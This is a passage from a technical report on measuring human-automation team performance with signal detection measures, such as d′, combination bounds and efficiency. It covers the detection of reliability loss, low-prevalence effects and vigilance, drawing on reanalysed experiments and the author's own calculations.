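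In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, operators received feedback after every image, yet trust stayed flat in both groups as the aid's reliability changed. The group that began with the reliable aid reported higher trust throughout. To find out whether operators have noticed a change, a tester should record their reliance or ask them whether the aid has changed.

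### Detecting a silent loss of reliability

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed an experiment that directly tested how quickly people notice a decline in an aid's reliability. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was initially either 75% or 90% reliable. Each person completed 12 scenarios, each beginning with 60 to 100 training items that established how reliable the aid was. For the next 100 items, the aid's reliability was either unchanged or 5 or 10 percentage points lower, with no alert. Participants checked the aid's individual verdicts during these items and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that its reliability had declined. The aid's errors were false alarms in half the scenarios and misses in the other half, but the reanalysis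 model did not include this difference.

Tan and colleagues fitted curves relating the loss to the probability of a report within the first 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 items. They defined the detection threshold as the loss at which this probability reaches 50%. For reports within 100 items, the threshold was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. The 95% interval for the difference was 1.1 to 3.2 points. For reports within 40 items, both thresholds were close to 10 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The 20-item thresholds of 18 and 16 points are extrapolations, because no scenario had a loss above 10 points.

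The higher threshold does not by itself show that a good record makes people worse at noticing a decline. Like a hit rate, a threshold based on reports depends on how readily someone presses the button, and a person who presses it readily will have a low threshold whether or not they can tell a failing aid from a stable one. The scenarios with no loss make it possible to separate willingness to report from ability to detect the change. If a scenario with a 10-point loss counts as a "defective" item and a scenario with no loss as a "sound" one, the fitted curves give a hit rate, a false-alarm rate and a d′ for noticing the change (own calculation from the published intercepts and slopes).

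| Items so far | Start at 75%: reports with no loss | Reports with 10-point loss | Noticing d′ | Start at 90%: reports with no loss | Reports with 10-point loss | Noticing d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 14% | 1.0 | 1% | 14% | 1.4 |
| 40 | 7% | 49% | 1.5 | 2% | 53% | 2.2 |
| 60 | 14% | 73% | 1.7 | 4% | 79% | 2.6 |
| 80 | 22% | 85% | 1.8 | 6% | 89% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 31% | 91% | 1.8 | 9% | 94% | 2.9 |

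On these figures, people were better at noticing a 10-point loss in reliability from 90% than from 75%. The threshold was lower when reliability started at 75% because participants were more willing to report a failure, including when there was none. By the end, c was about −0.4 from 75% and −0.1 from 90%. The same holds for a 5-point loss. The curves imply that 68% of participants report it within 100 items from 75% and 55% do from 90%, but noticing d′ is about 1.0 from 75% and 1.5 from 90%. Tan and colleagues say that the 90% condition was not worse overall, and suggest that starting with a more reliable aid makes people more cautious about reporting.

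These values are rough because they come from cumulative first reports. A participant could press the button only once per scenario, so someone who pressed it early for no good reason scored a hit if the scenario contained a loss. The curves also describe a participant with an average readiness to report, but people varied widely in that readiness. Averaging the probabilities over this variation lowers noticing d′ at 100 items to about 1.3 when reliability fell from 75% and about 2.0 when it fell from 90% (own approximation), but the order remains the same.

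There is also a statistical reason to expect this order. Over 100 items, a 10-point loss doubles the expected number of errors from 10 to 20 if the aid starts at 90%, but raises it only from 25 to 35 if the aid starts at 75%. The number of errors also varies less by chance around 10 than around 25. If errors occur at random, an observer who counts them perfectly could distinguish the aid's performance before and after the loss with a sensitivity of about 2.8 from 90% and 2.2 from 75% (own calculation). The table's value of 2.9 is slightly above the 2.8 limit, which is another reason to treat it as approximate.

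False reports would matter more in real use than in the experiment, where two-thirds of the scenarios contained a loss of reliability. If only one in 20 stretches of 100 items contained a 10-point loss, about 13% of failure reports would be correct for the aid that started at 75% reliability and about 36% for the aid that started at 90% (own calculation). If most of their reports are wrong, operators may soon find that nobody acts on them.

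Noticing d′ measures how well a person distinguishes periods when the aid has got worse from periods when it has not, while team d′ measures how well the person and aid together distinguish scratched screens from unscratched ones. An operator can notice the decline quickly and still have a low team d′ because they are poor at finding scratches themselves. Someone who always inspects by hand may have a high team d′ without noticing that the aid has changed.

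### Choosing the windows

Each window for calculating team d′ should end when the aid's reliability changes, and a new one should start there. The tester knows when this happens in an experiment, but in service has to look for it, which can be done by scoring the aid's own verdicts on a sample of items with known answers. Team d′ is a poor guide to the timing because it also changes when operators behave differently.

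The tester needs at least two windows after the change, an early one to measure the effect of old habits and a late one to measure performance after adjustment. The tester should choose where the windows fall before seeing the data, since it is easy to find a flattering stretch afterwards. As Miller advises, the windows should all have the same number of defective items and the same number of sound items as each other.

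One workable plan uses three windows of 20 items each: the last 20 before the change, the first 20 after it, and items 81 to 100 after it. With a learning rate of 0.03, on average 76% of the initial gap between a person's estimate and the new reliability remains during the early window, and 7% during the late one. With a rate of 0.01, 41% remains during the late window (own calculation), so the slowest learners will still not have fully adjusted by then. If the drop in reliability is small, the test needs to be longer, because people may need 100 items or more to notice it. If the test has to stop sooner, the tester should describe the result as performance shortly after the change.

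Twenty items are too few to measure one person's d′ well. Longer windows would increase precision but mix early and late behaviour, so it is better to test more people. At a base rate of 0.3, 60 people make 360 decisions on defective items and 840 on sound ones in each window. If H is 0.6 and F is 0.4, the standard error of the pooled d′ is about 0.08 (own calculation). A bootstrap by person will usually give a larger figure, and a hierarchical model avoids pooling people.

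The tester should also plot reliance on the aid at each item position after the change, and note the item at which each person's behaviour first shifted for longer than one or two items. Doing the same for a control group whose aid stays the same shows how often people seem to notice a decline that never happened.

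## Comparing the team with its members and with the best possible team

In a quality-control experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, students sorted simulated products into intact and faulty ones. Their d′ was 1.8 when they worked alone and 2.0 when an automated aid advised them. The researchers had set the aid's own d′ at 2.6. We can't judge from the team's d′ alone whether the aid was worth having. The small improvement over working alone could easily be due to chance, and the aid would have done much better without the students. With neutral criteria, a d′ of 2.0 means about 16 errors per 100 products, and 2.6 means about 10 (own calculation).

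The three benchmarks for a team's d′ are the aid's d′ alone, the person's d′ alone, and the highest d′ the two could reach by combining their information. If the team's d′ is below the aid's, the person's involvement is reducing sensitivity, and if it is below the person's, the aid is reducing it. All three benchmarks can change when the aid's reliability changes, so a tester needs new values for each window.

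The d′ values being compared also need to come from similar numbers of items and use the same correction for perfect scores. In Okamura and Yamada's second drone experiment, the group without cues began in good weather with a team d′ of 1.67, below both the drone's 2.35 and the 1.85 of people working alone. Mixing the decisions of two unbiased inspectors cannot produce a d′ below both of theirs, so the limit that a sample of eight images places on d′ probably lowered the team's value.

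### The combination bound

Suppose the person and the aid each have graded evidence about an item, and the team adds the two together. Put both kinds of evidence on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. The averages for defective and sound items are then d_p apart for the person and d_a apart for the aid. If the team gives them weights w_p and w_a, the averages of the weighted sum are w_p d_p + w_a d_a apart. If the two members' errors are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of √(w_p² + w_a²), so

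team d′ = (w_p d_p + w_a d_a) / √(w_p² + w_a²)

This is largest when each member's weight is proportional to that member's d′. The result is the combination bound:

d′ bound = √(d_p² + d_a²)

For a person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 1.68, the bound is 2.61. The weights don't have to be exact, since equal weights would give 2.60. (The archived copy of Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 paper omits the squares from this formula. Without them the answer would be 1.92, which is less than the person achieves alone.)

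Independent errors are a strong assumption. A puddle that looks like a pothole to the software may look like one to the person too. If the noise in their evidence has a correlation of ρ, the bound becomes

√[(d_p² + d_a² − 2ρ d_p d_a) / (1 − ρ²)]

With a correlation of 0.5, the bound in the example falls from 2.61 to 2.15 (own calculation), so even using the aid perfectly would help the person little. Experimenters who simulate an aid usually draw its errors at random, which makes them independent of the person's. In real use, the detector and the inspector work from the same blurred photograph, so they may make the same mistakes. The tester can check for this by having both judge the same items separately and counting how often their mistakes coincide.

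The bound also assumes that the aid passes on graded evidence and that the person can combine it with their own. In the road survey, the participant has nothing to combine, so the practical limit is the d′ of the better inspector, unless the participant can tell which images suit which inspector.

Efficiency expresses how close a team comes to the bound:

efficiency = (observed d′ / ideal d′)²

The ratio is squared because d′² grows in proportion to the amount of independent evidence. For example, four independent looks at an item give twice the d′ of a single look and four times the d′². A team with an efficiency of 50% therefore performs as well as an ideal team with half the evidence.

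Efficiency is hard to measure precisely for one person. With 50 defective and 50 sound items, a team d′ of 2.43 has a standard error of about 0.33. Its efficiency against a bound of 2.61 is 87%, with a standard error of about 24 percentage points even if the bound is known exactly (own calculation), so some estimates will exceed 100% by chance. It is better to report efficiency for a group, with a confidence interval from resampling the participants.

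### A worked example with a yes-or-no aid

Many aids report only "defect" or "no defect", which discards some of their evidence. Suppose the person again has a d′ of 2, the aid is 80% reliable with equal error rates, and half the items are defective. After the aid reports a defect, the item has an 80% chance of being defective. By the rule from the first section, the person's best β is then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the best c is ln(0.25)/2, or −0.69. After the aid reports no defect, the best c is +0.69.

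With these criteria, the person reports 95.5% of the defective items that the aid has flagged and 62.1% of those it has passed. For sound items, the person reports 37.9% of those flagged and 4.5% of those passed. The team's rates are

H = 0.8 × 0.955 + 0.2 × 0.621 = 0.888

F = 0.2 × 0.379 + 0.8 × 0.045 = 0.112

and team d′ is 2.43 (own calculation). Someone who ignored the aid would have a d′ of 2.00, and someone who always obeyed it would have 1.68.

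The gap between 2.43 and 2.61 arises because the aid's messages don't distinguish a deep hole from a doubtful shadow. No user could recover that missing evidence, so efficiency against the bound is 87% at best. For a yes-or-no aid, the tester should therefore report both the bound and the best d′ possible with the messages the person received. The second figure depends on the base rate, but in this example it is still about 2.43 when only 30% of the items are defective (own calculation).

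### How far real teams fall short

Bartlett and McCarley compared people's performance with the performance predicted by seven rules for combining two opinions. They analysed data from 108 people who did the blue-or-orange task described earlier, across three experiments. Participants knew that the aid, which had a d′ of 3, was right 93% of the time. They saw the aid's verdict before each image and learned after each answer whether they had been correct.

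The table shows what each rule gives in the worked example and how far its predictions were above or below the participants' actual d′ across the three experiments. The middle column is this report's own calculation.

| Rule | Team d′ in the worked example | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each member's evidence by its d′ (the bound) | 2.61 | +1.00 |
| Give both members' evidence equal weight | 2.60 | +0.92 |
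| Use the best criterion after each message | 2.43 | +0.69 |
| Report a defect if either member does | 2.30 | +0.46 |
| Let the better member decide everything | 2.00 | +0.29 |
| In a disagreement, follow the aid as often as it is usually right | 1.74 | +0.11 |
| In a disagreement, toss a coin | 1.84 | −0.27 |

The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.54 on average, but they would have done better still by copying its answers. The published differences correspond to a d′ of roughly 2.2 for people alone, 2.7 for the team and 3.7 for the best possible team, which gives an efficiency of about 53% (own calculation). *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that human-automation teams with such an aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people working together.

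The rule of following the aid as often as it is usually right came closest to the participants' d′, but it was a poor description of their behaviour. Someone who followed the aid in 93% of disagreements would have a far more extreme criterion after each message than the participants had. Because different behaviour can produce the same d′, Bartlett and McCarley also compared the criteria.

Two explanations fitted the data about equally well. In the first, people shift their criterion in the right direction after each of the aid's verdicts, but not far enough. The estimated criteria were −0.54 after one verdict and 0.60 after the other, while the best values were −1.19 and 1.19. In the second, each person settles disagreements in the aid's favour with some fixed probability. To fit the data, that probability had to be spread evenly from 0 to 1 across participants, which Bartlett and McCarley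 found implausible. A future experiment could distinguish the two by varying how clear the images are. People who shift a criterion should overrule the aid mostly when the image is clear, while people who defer at random should overrule it equally often whether or not the image is clear.

Insufficient shifts may not be the whole explanation. If everyone had a d′ of about 2.2 and used the average criteria above, team d′ would be about 3.0 (own calculation), but the observed value was 2.7. Differences between people could account for part of this gap, because the loss from barely using the aid is larger than the gain from using it well. Participants may also have looked less carefully at images that came with an answer.

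### Why efficiency can fall as the aid improves

Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, repeated the comparison with aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's performance, but the 60% aid did not. Efficiency was close to ideal with the 60% aid and fell to very low levels as reliability increased.

This follows if people give too little weight to every aid. An aid close to chance deserves almost no weight, so ignoring it barely lowers the team's performance. The more reliable the aid is, the more evidence a sceptical user ignores. The next table shows this for a person with a d′ of 2 using yes-or-no aids with equal error rates, at a base rate of 50%. The values are this report's own calculations, and the brackets show efficiency relative to the bound.

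| Reliability | Aid's d′ | Bound | Person ignores the aid | Person shifts the criterion half as far as they should | Person shifts it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 2.06 | 2.00 (94%) | 2.03 (97%) | 2.04 (98%) |
| 85% | 2.07 | 2.88 | 2.00 (48%) | 2.48 (74%) | 2.64 (84%) |
| 96% | 3.50 | 4.03 | 2.00 (25%) | 3.26 (65%) | 3.66 (83%) |

Someone who makes half the correct shift, as the 2017 participants roughly did, has both their highest d′ and their lowest efficiency with the best aid. Efficiency is therefore a poor basis for choosing between aids. It indicates how much a team could still gain from better training or a better display, which is almost nothing with the 60% aid.

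The same arithmetic can mislead a tester when an aid gets worse during a test. If a storm cuts the aid's reliability from 96% to 60% and the person then ignores the aid, efficiency rises to 94% even though team d′ falls to the person's own level. Reporting efficiency without d′ would make it look as if the team had improved during the storm.

Giving the aid too little weight also has an advantage when a failure goes unnoticed. Suppose a person keeps the criteria that suited the 96% aid after its reliability has fallen to 60%. If they had used the good aid perfectly, their d′ drops from 3.66 to 1.10, well below what they could do alone, but if they had moved their criteria only half as far as they should have, it drops from 3.26 to 1.76 (own calculation). It would be wise to find out how soon operators would notice a failure before training them to follow a good aid more closely.

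### Is there a reliability below which an aid does harm?

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed experiments on imperfect diagnostic aids and estimated that people tended to do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. Rein and colleagues' more recent estimate, discussed above, is slightly lower but too uncertain to confirm or rule out that figure.

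Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, meta-analysed people's behaviour instead of their performance. The more often an aid's alarms were right, the more often people followed them without checking (slope 0.74), and the same was true of its passes (slope 0.89). People also checked the aid's verdicts more often when it performed worse. These results suggest that people adjust gradually to the aid's quality, but they do not show at what point the aid stops helping.

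In principle, there is no threshold at 70%. The combination bound is higher than the person's own d′ whenever the aid's d′ is above zero and the errors are independent. Even if the aid gives only yes-or-no messages, a person with a d′ of 2 could reach 2.17 with a 70% reliable aid and 2.04 with a 60% reliable one (own calculation). A little distraction or misplaced trust could easily cancel such small gains. A threshold found in experiments therefore reflects how people use aids under particular conditions, and it should vary with the person's skill.

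The other half of Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment shows how a weak aid can do harm. They tested 80 students in four groups of 20. Two groups had the aid with a d′ of 2.6, and two had one with a d′ of 1.05, whose alarms and passes were each right 70% of the time. With each aid, one group learned after every decision whether that decision was right.

| Aid's d′ | Feedback | Team d′ | Combination bound | Efficiency |
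|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | Yes | 2.48 | 3.16 | 62% |
| 2.6 | No | 2.00 | 3.16 | 40% |
| 1.05 | Yes | 1.61 | 2.07 | 60% |
| 1.05 | No | 1.60 | 2.07 | 60% |

(The last two columns are own calculations from the students' average d′ of 1.79 without an aid.)

With the weaker aid, the students did significantly worse than they had alone. Efficiency was also far from ideal, unlike in the 2021 study, so people don't always come close to the bound with a poor aid. Feedback helped only the students with the better aid, and even they did not reach the aid's own d′.

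Wiczorek and Meyer concluded that students relied too much on the weaker aid, perhaps because they felt they should work with it as a team. The criterion shifts do not clearly support this conclusion. The best shift for that aid is about 0.47 in each direction (own calculation). With feedback, the students shifted by 0.6 on average after an alarm and 0.5 after a pass. Without feedback, they shifted by 0.5 and 0.2. Some individuals may have relied on the aid far too much and others too little. The students may also have been tired, because the 200 aided decisions always came last, after 200 practice and unaided decisions.

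*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) tested certified airport screeners and students, who looked for guns and knives in X-ray images. The aid was 75% reliable, and participants could choose how much help it gave or turn it off. Students with the aid had a d′ of 1.49, compared with 1.15 for students without it. Screeners with the aid had a d′ of 2.33, compared with 2.29 for screeners without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The aid thus helped the less skilled group, although the difference in benefit between students and screeners fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

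The four groups had only 15 people each, but in an earlier test without the aid, those who would later get it did not differ significantly in skill from those who would not. Testing skill beforehand is a useful precaution when different people provide the aided and unaided results.

The screeners could have gained more from the aid. It never missed a weapon, and its only errors were false alarms and frames around the wrong object. If these were equally common, the aid correctly passed three-quarters of the harmless bags. A screener who accepted every pass and judged the other bags as before would have had a d′ of about 2.9 (own calculation). But the screeners knew only that the aid could sometimes fail, so they had no reason to treat its passes as certain. Three of the 15 never turned it on.

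### What the X-ray experiment shows about a weak aid

Zhou's subway-baggage experiment compared yes-or-no alarms with graded ones at reliabilities of 70%, 80% and 90%. The graded alarm added the messages "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images the aid classified with less confidence. Each participant judged 100 images with each kind of alarm.

Team d′ rose with reliability when the alarm was yes-or-no. With the graded alarm, team d′ rose from 70% to 80% reliability but fell to 1.87 at 90%, below the aid's own d′ of 2.56. The interaction between alarm type and reliability was significant (p = 0.007), and so was the difference between the two alarms at 90%. Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable aids and yes-or-no alarms for more reliable ones.

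The first half of that recommendation has little support, because the two alarms did not differ significantly at 70% or 80%. The poor result at 90% is also hard to explain by a lack of information, because anyone who treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe" would have had exactly the yes-or-no alarm. The extra messages could have confused people, as Zhou suggests, but with six people per group, one or two confused people could have lowered the average considerably.

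Zhou also reports that the person added most when the aid was least reliable. With yes-or-no alarms, team d′ was about 70% higher than the aid's own d′ at 70% reliability, 41% higher at 80%, and 11% higher at 90%. The table converts these gains back to d′ (own calculation).

| Reliability | Aid's d′ | Implied team d′ | Bound if people alone have a d′ of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | 1.79 | 2.26 |
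| 80% | 1.68 | 2.37 | 2.61 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 2.84 | 3.25 |

The 70% gain compares the team only with the aid. Zhou estimates that most participants would have had a d′ of about 2 without help. If so, the weakest aid lowered their d′ by about 0.2, and despite the gain, they would have done better with the aid switched off.

But nobody tested the participants without the aid, and the conclusion depends on their unaided d′. If the six people in the 70% group had an unaided d′ of 1.5, the aid raised it to 1.79 and their efficiency was 95%. If their unaided d′ was 2, their efficiency was only 62% (own calculation). Testing each person on one block of 100 images without the aid would have shown which value was closer.

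Zhou also excluded a participant whose accuracy was below the aid's, reasoning that he must have misunderstood or ignored the instructions. But people can understand the task and still do worse than a good aid, as the participants in the colour and quality-control tasks did. Excluding them makes the remaining teams look better compared with the aid. Bartlett and McCarley used a safer rule in 2017. They excluded people with an unaided d′ below 0.5, whatever their results with the aid, and checked that including them did not change the pattern of results. Zhou recruited 21 people and analysed 18, but explains only this exclusion.

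### When the aid's confidence is informative

Graded messages, which show the strength of the aid's evidence, helped participants in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments about as much as messages that gave only the aid's answer. Two of the three experiments showed the strength as a number, such as "Orange 2.14", and the third showed only the colour. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 with the number and by 0.55 without it, so participants appear to have ignored the number. Graded messages should help because a person can accept the aid's answer when its evidence is strong and use their own judgement when it is weak. Even a simple rule, such as overruling the aid only when the number was low, could have helped participants.

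More recent work measures how useful such a signal is. It uses an area under a curve (AUC), which is the probability that the aid was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information, and an AUC of 1 means that it separates right from wrong answers perfectly. This area differs from the ROC area discussed earlier, which compares defective items with sound ones.

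Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derived how much a person could gain from this signal. Let h be the person's chance of being right, θ the AI's accuracy, and m the distance between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The best policy is to accept the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right, given its confidence, is higher than h. The resulting accuracy is

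h × [θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + m)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [logit(h) − logit(θ)]/m − m/2. Here Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal curve below x, and logit(p) is ln[p/(1 − p)]. The first term covers the items on which the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers the correct AI answers that the person accepts. The AUC is Φ(m/√2).

Li and Steyvers then tested 110 people, each paired with one of five simulated AIs. Participants watched moving dots in four colours, said which colour was most common, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. They learned the right answer after each of the 100 trials. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to each group's accuracy before advice (own calculation).

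| AI accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, better confidence estimates from the AI raised participants' final accuracy from 67% to 78%. An AI that was right only 55% of the time, about as often as the participants, also brought them to 78%. From accuracy alone, a tester would have expected this AI to be the least useful of the five.

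Participants came close to the formula's predictions, but the formula is not a true upper limit for them. It assumes a person is equally sure of every answer, but people know some of their answers are guesses and can use the AI more selectively. It also assumes the person does equally well whether the AI is confident or not. If both find the same images difficult, the gain will be smaller.

It is unclear why these people used the AI's confidence when Bartlett and McCarley's participants did not. Signal quality cannot fully explain the difference, because the numbers in the colour task had an AUC of about 0.90 (own calculation), almost the same as that of the third AI in the table. The way the information was presented may also matter. Li and Steyvers showed the AI's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, after participants had given their own answer and rated their confidence on the same scale.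 In the colour task, the number came before the image and had no obvious maximum.

A computer can also combine the person's and the AI's answers. In *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues, 2025), people drove two simulated robots and judged which one responded to the controls with less delay. The difficulty was adjusted to keep people right about 70% of the time, and the AI was also right 70% of the time. On each trial, the computer took the answer given with higher confidence.

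When the AI's confidence was informative (based on people with an AUC of at least 0.65), this rule was right 75% of the time, and pooling gained about five percentage points. When it was not (an AUC of 0.55 or less), the rule was right 70% of the time, and pooling gained almost nothing. The rule also did better than letting the person make the final choice when the person and the AI disagreed.

When confidence is uninformative, the rule can replace a person's correct answer with a wrong one that the AI gave with high confidence. In simulated pairs, Nguyen and colleagues found that the better member alone slightly outperformed the rule. They call this difference highly significant, but the test statistic they report (t = 1.15) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.25.

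If an aid's reliability changes, the tester should measure the AUC of its confidence separately in good and bad conditions. Some aids, like the vision-language models described earlier, stay confident in fog. A team that had learned to accept such an aid's confident answers in clear weather would keep accepting them in fog, and a computer that always chose the more confident answer would do the same.

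## Reading d′ together with accuracy

A road authority that pays for a pothole survey will want to know what share of the images the team judged correctly, and d′ does not answer that question. Accuracy does, but it depends on the base rate and the criterion as well as on how well the team distinguishes potholes from sound road. If p is the base rate,

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

When defects are rare, nearly all of this total comes from the second term, so a team can score well by passing almost everything.

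### How the two measures part

The table compares two pairs of teams (own calculations).

| Base rate | Team | H | F | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Passes every image | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| 30% | Makes both errors equally often | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% | 1.05 |
| 2% | Neutral (c = 0) | 0.84 | 0.16 | 84% | 2.0 |
| 2% | Strict (c = 1) | 0.50 | 0.023 | 97% | 2.0 |

The first two teams have the same accuracy, but one finds no potholes and the other finds 70% of them. The last two distinguish potholes from sound road equally well, but the strict team's accuracy is 13 percentage points higher. In 1,000 images with 20 potholes, the strict team raises 22 false alarms and misses 10 potholes, while the neutral team raises 155 false alarms and misses about 3 potholes.

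Passing every image would give 98% accuracy, which is higher than either team's. An inspector with a d′ of 2 would maximize accuracy by setting c at about 1.95, and would then be right 98.2% of the time but find only 17% of the potholes (own calculation).

Real aids have the same problem. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested airport screeners with a simulated explosives detector they describe as very realistic. It flagged 48 of 64 bombs and raised 32 false alarms on the other 470 images, so it was right 91% of the time. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 88% of the time (own calculation). Accuracy differs by only three percentage points between a detector that finds three-quarters of the bombs and one that finds none, whereas d′ is about 2.2 for the first and 0 for the second.

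### Four patterns after a change in conditions

When conditions go from good to bad, d′ and accuracy may both fall, only one may fall, or neither may fall. The next table gives an example of each pattern at a base rate of 0.3 (own calculations). Each cell shows the values before and after the change.

| Pattern | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall | 0.84, 0.69 | 0.16, 0.31 | 84%, 69% | 2.0, 1.0 | 0, 0 |
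| Only accuracy falls | 0.84, 0.98 | 0.16, 0.50 | 84%, 64% | 2.0, 2.1 | 0, −1.0 |
| Only d′ falls | 0.90, 0.45 | 0.26, 0.07 | 79%, 79% | 1.9, 1.4 | −0.3, 0.8 |
| Neither falls | 0.84, 0.50 | 0.16, 0.023 | 84%, 83% | 2.0, 2.0 | 0, 1.0 |

If d′ and accuracy both fall, the team has probably become worse at distinguishing defective items from sound ones. The aid's own d′ and the manual rate then help show whether the aid, the person or over-trust is responsible. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), for example, time pressure lowered both accuracy and sensitivity in people who screened luggage with an automated aid. They did not seem to depend on the aid more, but they searched a smaller area of images without a target, so hasty searching is a more likely cause than over-trust.

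If only accuracy falls, either the criterion or the base rate has changed. In the example, the team has started to report anything doubtful, as the change in c shows. If H and F have both stayed the same, the base rate must have changed. The strict team from the first table would be right 97% of the time at a base rate of 2% but only 83% of the time at 30%, without judging any kind of image differently. A storm that opened new potholes could raise the base rate in this way. The tester can remove the effect of the base rate by using the same value of p in the accuracy formula for both periods.

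If d′ falls but accuracy does not, a stricter criterion may have hidden a real loss in sensitivity. The team in the third row misses 55% of the potholes instead of 10%, but it also raises so few false alarms that its accuracy stays at 79%. A lower base rate in the bad period could also hide a loss, so the tester needs the base rate for each period as well as c. The fall in d′ may also not be real if the team raised almost no false alarms, as explained below.

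In the last row, d′ and accuracy are both stable, even though the team now misses half the potholes instead of 16%. At this base rate, the false alarms it avoids almost exactly offset the extra misses. The tester should therefore look at H and F even when both measures are stable. The tester may also want to check that the aid got worse on the test items, and whether people kept up the team's performance by inspecting more images by hand.

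A measure may have fallen even if the drop was not statistically significant, so the tester should compare the confidence intervals for the two changes before deciding which pattern the data fit.

### Rare defects and the criterion

When potholes are rare, most doubtful marks are shadows or old repairs, so an inspector needs stronger evidence to justify a report. If misses and false alarms are equally serious, the rule from the first section gives an inspector with a d′ of 2 a best c of 0.42 at a base rate of 30%, 1.47 at 5%, and 1.95 at 2%.

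People shift their criterion in this direction too. *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, a 2005 paper by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, made the effect widely known. Misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts. If d′ stayed the same, the criterion must have moved by about 0.95 (own calculation).

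*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis that tested whether d′ stays the same when targets become rare. It combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between search tasks in which 40% to 60% of displays contained a target and tasks in which 1% to 30% did. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations of people's scores (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37), so it could easily be due to chance.

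The evidence for a stricter criterion is strong, but the estimated average shift may be too large. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. The result for d′ is also an average, and they expect the result of a new study to fall between −0.66 and 0.92, so rare targets could still lower d′ in a particular task.

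The shift was larger when people learned after each item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which may encourage people to expect nothing next time. Caruso and colleagues therefore suspect that laboratory studies exaggerate the effect for jobs where feedback comes late or never. They cite a road-hazard test in which the effect appeared only with feedback.

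Without feedback, the criterion can also move the other way. When people classify items one at a time and one category becomes rarer, they sometimes start to include items in it that they would previously have left out. An inspector on a newly resurfaced road might start reporting shallow dips as potholes. However, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable sign of this reversal in visual search.

Someone who tests at a base rate of 30% to predict performance at 2% can thus expect d′ to carry over better than accuracy or the miss rate. How much stricter people become about reporting a signal in service will depend partly on the feedback they get there.

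People can also miss fewer rare targets without changing their criterion. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added trials with known targets and feedback throughout a search for rare letters. Misses fell, mainly for the kinds of target that appeared often in the added trials. Eye tracking suggested that these trials had guided attention towards the features of those targets. If planted potholes have the same effect in a road survey, they may only help inspectors find similar potholes.

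### Long watches

Storms usually come late in an experimental session. Researchers have known since Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s that people watching for occasional targets detect fewer of them as time passes, an effect called the vigilance decrement. If it lowers d′, a tester could mistake the effect of a long session for the effect of a failing aid.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this research. Studies regularly find that people's criterion becomes stricter, but researchers still disagree about when d′ falls. In the 1970s, Raja Parasuraman concluded that it fell only when items came in quick succession and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In 1995, See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions and found that d′ fell in a much wider range of tasks.

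Thomson and colleagues then argued that many of these falls in d′ were not real. Their participants watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, some of the non-target words named animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. d′ fell over time when the researchers calculated it from all the words, but when they used only the targets and these similar words, d′ did not fall and only the criterion changed.

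Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a stricter criterion normally lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate is already near zero, only the hit rate can fall, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

Suppose an inspector's true d′ stays at 4 throughout a watch, but the inspector becomes stricter, with the criterion c rising from about 0.5 in the first period to 1.2 in the last. Each period has 15 defective and 75 sound items. The inspector finds 14 defects in the first period and 12 in the last, and raises no false alarms in either. If the analyst replaces the false-alarm rate of 0 with 0.01, the estimated d′ falls from 3.8 to 3.2 (own calculation), although the true d′ has not changed.

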